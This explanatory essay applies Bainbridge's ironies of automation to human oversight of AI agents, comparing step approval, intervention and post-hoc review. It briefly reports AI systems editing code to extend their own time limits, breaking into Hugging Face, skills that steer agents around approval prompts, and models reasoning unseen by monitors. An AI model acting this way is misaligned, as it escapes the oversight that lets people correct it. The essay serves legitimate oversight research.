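# Bainbridge's ironies of automation and step-by-step oversight of AI agents

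## Bainbridge's ironies and the ways to oversee an AI agent

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person stays responsible for the rest. The phrase comes from the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating an industrial process leaves its operator to watch a system that rarely fails and to take over when it does, the tasks that automation makes hardest. Her argument has been revived for AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or editing files. A step is one action together with its result, and the trace is the record of the steps, including any reasoning the agent displays. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the outcome.

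Suppose a finance officer at a wholesale company asks an agent to compare last year's sales at its five branches and recommend where to give up warehouse space. The run takes 40 steps. At step 4, the agent combines the five sales files and treats all the amounts as euros. Four branches report in euros, but the British one reports in pounds. The agent carries out the remaining 36 steps competently. It works out sales per square metre, draws the charts and writes a two-page memo recommending that the company shrink the British warehouse. British sales look low in the memo, but no lower than they might be in a poor year.

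At step 4, anyone who had the file open and knew how the British branch keeps its books could easily have seen the mistake. By step 40, it appears only as a slightly short bar in a chart. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, describe the same pattern in spreadsheet work, where errors that a user could see at the step where they occur are hidden in the aggregate. They cite an estimate that up to 27 percent of agent failures corrupt the underlying data or state while the result looks correct. Bainbridge's work is the starting point for the argument that the officer would do better to approve, correct or take over individual steps than to read the finished memo carefully.

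### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to replace them by automating as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. Bainbridge sorts these tasks into two kinds. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

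Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. Experienced process operators can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has been watching the automatic system may have become a novice again. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, which calls for unusual actions. If they are out of practice, they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

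It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve such knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge considered classroom teaching a poor substitute. In her day, former manual operators still monitored the automated plants. She reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would have no chance to learn.

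Operators also rely on what Bainbridge calls working storage, their running picture of the current state of the process. It holds predictions and decisions they have already made rather than raw readings, for instance that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that a certain valve can therefore wait. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who must take over immediately when an automatic system fails don't have that time, so they act on very little information.

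Bainbridge thought monitoring was humanly impossible, though it looks like the easier task. She relied on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and operators do not closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. The operator also cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place, it is hard to say how much that judgement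 is worth.

Bainbridge describes this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is steering the process as it runs. Her remedies try to restore some of that control. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If management finds that idea laughable, it must pay for simulators. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies more than fixed responses. Operators get practice in their ordinary work when alarms are frequent, but they get none when the automation hardly ever needs them. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony.

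The job is also a poor one, which Bainbridge calls "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Both keep changing while the operator thinks, so much of her advice depends on how quickly someone or something must respond. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, only an automatic response is fast enough. If the process can run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. She ends by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

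### The paper's reception

Barry Strauch of the US National Transportation Safety Board gives the fullest account of the paper's influence in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). He found that 1,800 works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for a well-known 1980 article on flight-deck automation by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. He attributes the paper's influence partly to its timing. After a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979, investigators found operator errors among the causes, and managers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge was one of a handful of researchers who explained why removing the operators could make matters worse.

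Strauch then matches the ironies to accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, and soon afterwards they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, but his corrections made each swing larger than the last. The ship heeled to 24 degrees and 298 people were injured before the captains ran back and steadied it. Bainbridge had predicted almost exactly this oscillation for an operator who takes over without practice or an understanding of what the process is doing.

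In another case, a Boeing 747SP lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiral dive from which the crew only just recovered. Strauch uses the accident to illustrate the limits of long monitoring. It also fits Bainbridge's warning, which he does not mention here, that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The branch memo is somewhat similar, since its 36 competent steps make the bad one hard to see. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, draws a lesson from the same flight for generative AI, whose users may likewise be unsure where and how to step in.

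Accidents that a reviewer picks because they fit a theory cannot show how often the theory holds. Strauch himself reports that major accidents in the United States became rarer as airlines replaced nearly the whole fleet with highly automated aircraft. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon there in 1983, but when he was writing, the most recent fatal airliner crash had been in 2013. He credits better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training. He still considers the ironies unresolved, because no developer can promise a system without surprises and the public will continue to demand a human backup. Automation can therefore make the system as a whole safer while leaving the operator worse prepared, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument because that argument concerns the operator.

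Later authors have mostly added to Bainbridge's list of ironies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to Bainbridge's own field, arguing that training and procedures designed to make people less variable remove the adaptability that keeps imperfect systems running. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that the original warnings still apply to AI and adds five more, including that people have difficulty understanding AI systems and that the systems' limits are opaque.

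### From the control room to the agent

Researchers now use two terms to describe the second mate's difficulty. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. It overlaps heavily with Bainbridge's working storage. In the branch case, the officer would have to see that step 4 combined the five files, realise that one of them was in pounds, and foresee that British sales would come out too low in every later table. An officer who watched the files load without thinking about currencies would have perceived the step without understanding it or anticipating the error. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people become less able to notice failures and take over when automation has been doing the task for them. Its causes include loss of situation awareness and loss of skill.

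Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply both ideas to agents. They argue that extended use of agents wears down the attention, judgement and task knowledge needed to oversee them. They also say that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone, so they must assess what it does during the run. They add a concern that has no parallel in Bainbridge. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so if tired users approve work without checking it carefully, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

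One objection is that people will learn to oversee agents, as they learned how far to trust a search engine. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, which requires keeping track of a plan as it unfolds. This makes the new task harder, but whether people can learn it is an empirical question. On this point, the position paper relies largely on self-reports and early studies.

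The analogy with the control room is also looser than it first looks, because an agent's run can often be paused. The sales files do not change while the officer studies them, and the agent can stay at step 5 until the next morning. In Bainbridge's account of take-over, much of the harm comes from a shortage of time. Here there may be no shortage, unless the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting the files or sending the memo to the branches. The rest of her argument does not depend on time pressure. On her account, an officer who no longer builds such comparisons will get worse at seeing what is wrong with one, and after thirty good runs will look less closely at the next. The officer has time to rebuild working storage, the mental picture of the run, from the trace, but this takes a lot of reading and nothing forces anyone to do it.

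### Five positions towards an agent

A person can take up any of five positions towards an agent, and can combine them in a single run.

| Position | When | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before the agent starts to act | Accepts or edits its plan |
| Live monitoring | During the run | Watches the agent work, with the power to interrupt it |
| Step approval | Before a proposed action | Says yes or no to that action |
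| Step intervention | At a particular step | Changes the course of the run by editing the step, redirecting the agent or doing the step by hand |
| Post-hoc review | After the run has ended | Judges the agent's work |

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) classify oversight differently. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 software developers and found at least four forms of oversight: a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Co-planning is close to plan approval. A priori control means configuring the agent before giving it a task, which sets limits for the run without involving the person in it.

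Under plan approval, the officer sees six lines before the run begins. One of them is "combine the branch sales files", which is sensible, so he accepts it. The mistake is not in the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level action. He could have added an instruction to convert everything to euros, but only if he had thought of currencies before seeing any file.

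Under live monitoring, step 4 goes past on the screen among file names and code, and the officer can stop the run if he notices it in time. This is almost the same monitoring task that Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues say that watching in real time can help people spot mistakes early, but that users often cannot keep up.

With step approval, the agent stops and asks to run a script that combines five files. The officer has no objection to combining files, so to find the mistake he would have to read the script and notice that it contains no conversion. He may also never be asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Combining files is neither risky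 nor irreversible, so a system that followed this recommendation would probably run step 4 without asking. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, it is notifying the person of an action he can no longer prevent.

With step intervention, the officer opens step 4, writes that the British amounts are in pounds, and has the agent convert them and redo the later steps. PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that Sabouri and colleagues built as an add-in for Microsoft Excel, works this way. It pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the cells it touches, can ask why the agent did it that way, and can edit that step alone. PISTA then regenerates any later steps that depend on the edit and keeps the old version for comparison. The officer could also convert the British file himself and hand it back.

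In post-hoc review he has the memo and the workbook, and can find the figures in pounds by checking the British total against the branch's own accounts or by following the trace back to step 4. He will do either only if something makes him suspicious. The trace may also mislead him, because the reasoning an agent displays does not always reflect what drove its actions. But he has as much time as he likes, and Bainbridge thought people solve problems well without time pressure.

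The phrase "human in the loop" covers both step approval and step intervention, which are very different. To approve a step, a person only has to answer yes or no. If the officer refuses the script, the agent learns that he did not want this action, but nothing about pounds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools at least let users distinguish denying one action from ruling out a whole approach. To intervene, a person has to say what should happen instead, so he must know where the run stands and how the task ought to go. These are the working storage and the long-term knowledge that Bainbridge's operators lost, and a person can approve forty steps without either.

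*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) clearly separates intervening in an agent's work from approving it. It grades agents by the role the design leaves to the user: operator (level 1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) or observer (5). A collaborator can edit the agent's contributions and take over its work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take control. In Bainbridge's terms, someone who intervenes returns to on-line control for one step, while someone who approves is still monitoring, with a veto. An experiment in which people approve steps carelessly is therefore weak evidence of how well they would correct them.

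## The case that acting at each step keeps people in the loop

Anyone who wants the finance officer to act during the run, and not just read the memo at the end, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People fall out of the loop because they do not process the state of the task as it develops.
2. Post-hoc review puts them in that position.
3. Acting at each step makes them process the state.
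4. They can do this at the agent's pace.

If all four premises hold, an officer who acts at every step will understand the run, and one who only reads the memo will not. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption, that a reviewer cannot later make up for what he missed while the agent was working. "Acting" is also ambiguous, since it can mean step approval or step intervention.

### Processing the state of the task

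The first premise follows fairly directly from Bainbridge's account of working storage, the operator's running picture of the process, because an operator who makes no predictions or decisions has little to put in it. She also cites a 1979 review by the psychologist Fergus Craik, which suggests that people remember data better the more they have thought about what it means. She wonders whether operators might therefore learn little about the process from a display so good that they can take it in without thinking. This is speculation, but it would apply equally to an agent whose screen sums up each step in one line.

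However, people in control can still miss things, because what they notice depends on what their actions require of them. Bainbridge says that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be as poor as someone who is only monitoring at noticing changes in the others. Suppose the officer edits the charts at step 30 to put the branches in alphabetical order. He is acting at a step, but he learns nothing about currencies because the edit doesn't require him to look at the amounts.

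There is even some evidence that people can think more when a machine is in control. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning in less depth under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. This evidence is thin because it relies on pilots' own reports. But an officer who isn't busy with formulas may likewise have time to ask whether sales per square metre is the right basis for giving up a warehouse.

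The premise is true, but it leaves out lost skill and misplaced trust. Both begin before the run, and having people process more of it will not remove them.

### What a reviewer can recover afterwards

A reviewer who does not trust the output alone can read the trace, but traces are long. Passi and Singh give an example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words, roughly the length of a research paper.

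Reviewing work after it is finished still has advantages that the second premise leaves out. Finished work does not change while somebody examines it. If the agent has done nothing irreversible, the officer can spend an afternoon on the workbook, ring a colleague at the British branch, or have a second agent build the comparison in a different way. Bainbridge found people to be impressive problem solvers when, as here, they are not under time pressure.

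A reviewer can also test the result without knowing how the agent produced it. Bainbridge recommends something similar for automatic checks on operators. Unless the operator has to follow a fixed sequence, she says, designers should check the effects of his actions, because this requires no assumption about his strategy. Comparing the British total with the branch's own accounts would catch the currency mistake whichever step had caused it. Someone who inspects the steps one at a time has to recognise the faulty one when it comes.

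This defence does not cover irreversible actions, because a review can establish what happened but cannot prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised payments and the publication of private data among the actions that make agents risky. Some work also becomes irreversible once people act on it. If the company relied on the memo to give notice on the warehouse on Monday, the officer's correction on Tuesday comes too late to stop it.

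It is also weaker where the result can't be understood without knowing how it was produced. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents on ordinary tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates the averages for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead picked one fly with plenty of labelled data and used it to represent all the others. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within the tolerance. Passi and Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

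No check on the figures could have exposed the shortcut, and it would have produced a wrong answer with a less typical fly. An output can also hide a broken rule. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

But the biologists found the proxy fly after the run had ended, by reviewing what the agent had done. Passi and Singh tell the story to show why post-hoc auditing is necessary. The story counts against reading only the output, but it doesn't show that anyone had to be present at the step. So the second premise is true of an officer who reads only the memo. It is doubtful for an officer who is willing to work through the trace, unless the agent has done something that nobody can undo. That officer's main obstacle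 is the amount of reading.

### Acting without thinking

Bainbridge's operators could fill in the log without noticing the readings, and an approval request has the same weakness. The officer has to click before step 5 can begin, but he can click without reading the script. If anything, the operator had to do more, since he at least had to write down the reading.

Bainbridge also says that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the sequence of actions themselves, that their actions are less integrated, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". An agent's proposal is advice of this kind, except that the agent also carries it out. An officer who approves forty steps gets practice in approving, but little of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need to learn a process. If he approves a faulty script, the run continues as smoothly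 as it would after a good one, whereas if he edits a step and the later figures change, he sees what his edit did.

An approver who checks each step carefully has a different problem, which is the added work. Bainbridge mentions a study, presented by A. R. Ephrath at a symposium in 1980, in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer to help. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to the workload. She reports no figures, so the study is weak evidence, but it suggests a difficulty for step approval. To judge the script at step 4 properly, the officer has to think through how he would combine the five files. By then he has done the hard part of the step himself, and the agent's proposal is one more thing to read. If he skips that thinking, his approval is a poor check on the script.

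Many steps are easier to check than to do. A ten-line script, for example, takes less time to read than to write. But the mistake at step 4 is an omission, and the officer won't notice that the currency conversion is missing unless he has already thought that there should be one.

Step intervention looks much better in this respect, since it requires some understanding of the run. But some of this advantage is only apparent, because when people can intervene whenever they like, an intervention is often the result of their attention rather than its cause. The officer, for example, corrects step 4 because he has already noticed the pounds.

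Acting at each step would make the officer pay attention only if the system required something he could not supply without thinking. It could require him to do every tenth step by hand, or to write down roughly what he expects British sales to be before the agent shows its figure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the second, which they call pre-commitment. Either would add to the officer's workload, as checking the computer did in Ephrath's study.

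### Levels of automation

The premise that acting makes people think is appealing partly because of an old way of grading automated systems by how much they leave to the person. The classic ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, as summarised in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), the computer gives no assistance at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and acts on its own.

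Step approval is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, who can only review what it has done.

If the officer does nothing, an agent that needs his approval waits, while one that he can only veto goes ahead. Approval therefore protects the company better while he is at lunch, but it gives no extra protection when he is at his desk and approves requests without reading them.

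Agent developers often mix the levels. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds three common patterns. An agent may ask before every potentially consequential action, act and then present the result for inspection, or run freely and halt only at a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. The third kind of agent moves between level 7 and level 5 within one run.

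A user may not get the level he believes he has chosen. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the harness, the software around the model, enforces some approval requests, while others exist only because the agent has been instructed to ask. A skill, a set of instructions that extends what an agent can do, can remove the instructed requests and guide the agent around the enforced ones.

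The scale's main limitation for the argument about staying in the loop is that it shows who decides but doesn't measure who understands. An officer who clicks through a run at level 5 may know less about it than one who reads the trace after a run at level 7. Step intervention has no fixed place on the scale, since it returns a single step to the person and then lets the agent resume. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open question under their approver level.

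### The agent's pace and its methods

Bainbridge concludes that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow", even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to see how far he agrees.

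An agent that stops for approval satisfies half of this condition, because the officer sets the rate. But at two minutes a step, a run of 40 steps takes 80 minutes of his attention, and Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Bainbridge also cites a comment by Ephrath and Young that operators need time to shift from one kind of activity to another, such as from monitoring to controlling, even when they control the shift themselves. The officer does not choose when to shift, because the agent stops when it reaches a step that needs him.

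If the agent doesn't stop, the rate at which it acts is a problem too. Passi and Singh consider monitoring during the run harder than auditing afterwards, because the user has to interpret the same mass of information while the agent is still acting. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar judgement from a researcher who analysed how an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face. The researcher said that agents generate so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor them without more AI. For a task as small as comparing five sales files, pausing does solve the problem of rate.

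Pausing does not make the agent's methods easier to follow. In another of the biology laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). A simple way to do this is to smooth the record of the leg's speed and count anything below a cutoff as stance. A trained classifier could use more information, including the fly's posture and the neighbouring video frames. But the cutoff comes close to what Bainbridge asked for, a method that people can follow, because the lead researcher, Ryo, could see it as a dotted line on a graph and check it against the movement.

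The graph also had limits. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that passed data from one to the other without adjusting for this would attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

Many users try to follow an agent's methods by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

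In one test, the researchers measured how hard a maths problem the models could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test solved none that would take longer than about six minutes.

OpenAI's own research supports this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models reason better without written steps, and they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. According to Mills, OpenAI also says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this.

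The officer may not lose much by this. AISI is concerned largely with automated monitors, where one AI system reviews another's work, and maths problems differ from office tasks. The officer can still read the script at step 4, because the agent has to write it before running it. Written reasoning was never very dependable either. Passi and Singh regard it as unstable evidence that is often incomplete or wrong.

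The loss matters most where a step contains a judgement. Suppose the agent excludes one branch from the averages as an outlier and gives no reason. The officer can see the exclusion, but not whether the agent found that the branch was shut for half the year or misread a column. He would have to work out which from the data, even if the agent waited for him. And if a model can do thinking that would take a student 40 minutes without writing any of it down, checking a single step may no longer be a small task.

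### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer" over many runs. People who use agents have fewer occasions to exercise the abilities that oversight requires, so those abilities fade. These people look for evidence less often and consider fewer points of view.

The user of an agent also has two jobs at once, getting the result and guarding against the agent's mistakes. To approve a step properly, the user would have to judge it as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and remember the plan and everything the agent has done so far. As the requests keep coming, the user pays less and less attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

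The phrase is stronger than the argument supports. Mitchell and colleagues describe damage from long use of automation and from routine approval. They do not argue that correcting an agent's steps, or doing some of them by hand, causes the same damage, and they recommend regular unaided work as a remedy. But if they are right about routine approval, a company that adds approval requests to keep its staff in the loop may achieve the opposite.

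Their remedies fall into six groups: strategic friction, decision design, behavioural monitoring, training, workload and scheduling, and role design. Strategic friction means making the user think before or during the run. It includes pre-commitment and prompting the user at high-stakes moments to state, for example, what assumption an approval rests on.

Decision design is meant to save people's attention for the choices that need it. The company specifies what the agent may do without asking, and software runs the checks that require no judgement. In the branch case, a check that all five files use the same currency would have been enough. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes, so that the user can judge related actions side by side. This amounts to post-hoc review in instalments, which is some way from acting at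 each step.

Behavioural monitoring measures whether people are still overseeing the agent. It is a bad sign if they spend less and less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Employers can also plant errors to see whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that all this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure of good oversight may become unreliable once people work towards it.

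The training they propose includes regular work without AI, much like the period of manual control that Bainbridge wanted in each shift. For scheduling, they propose breaks, rotation and shared shifts. For role design, they say the overseer should have relevant expertise and should not benefit from the approval. The finance officer would not meet the last requirement because he wants the memo.

Mitchell and colleagues assembled this list from earlier research, added some proposals of their own, and did not test it. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

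Besides the objection that people will adapt, they answer two others. One is that better explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs will solve the problem. They agree that these tools are necessary, but reply that explanations depend on the same abilities that agent use weakens. Users rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. This reply also counts against some of their own remedies, because a tired user can answer a prompt about assumptions as carelessly as he reads an explanation. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits are more convincing because, as they note, these do not depend on the user's judgement at the time.

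The other objection is that oversight will become obsolete once developers have aligned AI systems, so that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. The point about regulations shows only that companies have to provide oversight, not that it works. They have a better answer to the milder objection that training on users' preferences might weed out whatever undermines oversight. They say users prefer fluent and confident outputs even when these encourage them to rely on the system too much.

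### The conditions for a useful intervention

Passi and Singh object to treating intervention as the centre of oversight. They argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. They find that developers tend to emphasise intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

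The officer has his button at step 4, but he may not know that agents sometimes ignore units, and nothing on the screen draws his attention to the currencies. Passi and Singh want developers to show a few cues that matter for the task instead of a scrolling record of everything. Here, that could perhaps be the currency of each file beside its total. They also want users to be able to click on part of an output and see the steps behind it, so clicking on the short British bar would lead back to step 4. This would help a reviewer after the run at least as much as someone acting during it.

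More careful instructions before the run cannot easily replace acting at each step. The biologists argued over how much of the method to write into an agent's task. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while very full ones risked giving it the solution, so its success would show little about its competence. Ordinary users do not need a fair test, but the fuller they make their instructions, the more of the work they do themselves.

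The fieldwork shows in detail what it takes for specialists to find out what an agent did. It does not compare people who act at each step with people who review afterwards, and the biologists mostly examined runs that had already ended. Its agreement with Mitchell and colleagues is not independent confirmation, because Samir Passi co-wrote both works, as well as the interview study of 17 software developers.

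Passi and Singh also warn that people may take the blame for failures that others shaped. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. Step approval can easily put the officer there, since the log will show that he approved step 4 whether or not he had any real chance of seeing the mistake. Passi and Singh therefore direct half of their recommendations at the organisations that deploy agents. These organisations should secure access to the relevant logs before anything goes wrong and decide who may halt a run, demand a repeat or contest a result. They should also give that person the training and working hours to do it.

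## Experiments comparing people who control with people who monitor

Since the 1960s, engineers and psychologists have tested whether people notice a failure sooner when they do a task themselves than when they watch a machine do it. If doing the task doesn't help them notice sooner, there is much less reason to have the finance officer act during the run. In a typical experiment, the participant either steers a moving point on a screen or watches an autopilot steer it, and must report any change in how the system behaves.

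The earliest direct comparisons produced conflicting results. L. R. Young reported in 1969 that people who only watched took two to five times as long to detect a change as people who were steering. In 1975, A. R. Ephrath found that people in a simulated landing missed fewer failures, and detected them sooner, when an autopilot steered.

### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot

In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1977), Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel of the University of Illinois tried to find out why. They had five student pilots use a stick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a screen. Normally the stick mainly set the cursor's speed. In a simulated failure, it suddenly began to set mainly the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor tended to keep moving after the student had centred the stick. In a second condition, an autopilot steered instead,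 tuned to make errors about as large as the student's own. The students had six seconds to report each failure by pulling a trigger.

The five students reacted considerably faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, on a measure that combines correct detections with false alarms. However, with no other task to do, the students detected on average 48 percent of the failures when steering and 69 percent when monitoring, and every one of them detected more when monitoring. False alarms were only slightly more frequent when monitoring, occurring in about 14 percent of the intervals in which nothing had failed, compared with about 12 percent when steering. When the students also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the other hand, detection fell in both conditions, to 35 percent when steering and 52 percent when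 monitoring in the harder version of this task.

So steering made the students quicker but reduced their detections. A pilot might accept fewer detections in return for speed. The finance officer would do better with more detections, because his agent can wait for him.

The students controlling the cursor seem to have detected changes quickly through the feel of the stick. When the system changed, they began to move the stick differently to keep the cursor on target, and they could sense this within a second or two, before the error on the screen had grown large. But these corrections kept the error on the screen small, which made the change harder to see. Wickens and Kessel mention earlier anecdotal reports of people who adapted successfully to a changed system without noticing the change.

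An approval request has no equivalent of the stick. The officer's click feels the same whether or not the script converts the pounds.

In a follow-up reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens divided 18 students into three groups. One group steered for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout. This time the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who monitored. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The monitors did about as well as before, so the larger advantage came from better performance by the students who steered. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the five students in the first experiment, who had alternated between the roles, had come to rely on what they saw and paid too little attention to the stick.

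The results after the groups changed roles matter more for AI agents. Students who had steered first became better monitors than students who began by monitoring, while three earlier days of monitoring did not help the third group. Practice in monitoring gave only a small advantage in steering, and that advantage was gone by the second day. Kessel and Wickens later published the same pattern in a journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982).

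The evidence is modest because each group had only six people. The students who had steered first did better as monitors, when they were not touching the controls. They had learned how the system behaved by operating it beforehand. This supports Bainbridge's advice on regular manual work and is a reason for the officer to build some branch comparisons by hand, but it is not a reason to ask him for forty approvals.

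### When the monitor does better

Ephrath and R. E. Curry got the same result with 15 professional pilots in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977). The pilots flew simulated landings in low visibility while slow failures pushed the aircraft off its path, either sideways or in pitch. They noticed a failure significantly faster on an axis that the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves. Their workload was lowest when they monitored and highest when they had control.

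Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, brought the two lines of research together. In a simple one-axis tracking task, the person in control detected failures faster, but in the landing simulator, where there was more to do, the person monitoring did. Workload explains part of the difference, since someone busy flying has less attention left for noticing faults.

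Wickens and Kessel point out that the kind of failure also matters. In the tracking task, people had to steer in a new way after the failure, so they felt it. A slow drift off the landing path needs only a correction that feels like any other.

John Micalizzi's *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (1981) reports that Curry and Ephrath, in a 1976 paper, expected monitors to be faster than controllers if steering took up a lot of attention, the person in control was slow to adapt, or the effect of the failure was hard to tell from ordinary noise. The mistake at step 4 resembles the slow drift more than the changed stick. An officer who edited a formula after that mistake would find the spreadsheet behaving as usual, and British sales would look like those of a branch having a poor year.

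Monitoring takes effort too. Micalizzi gave people a second task while they watched for failures, and found that the two tasks competed when the second was harder to perceive, but not when it was harder to respond to. If this carries over to overseeing AI agents, an officer who reads his email while an agent's steps scroll past is doing two tasks that compete for the same capacity.

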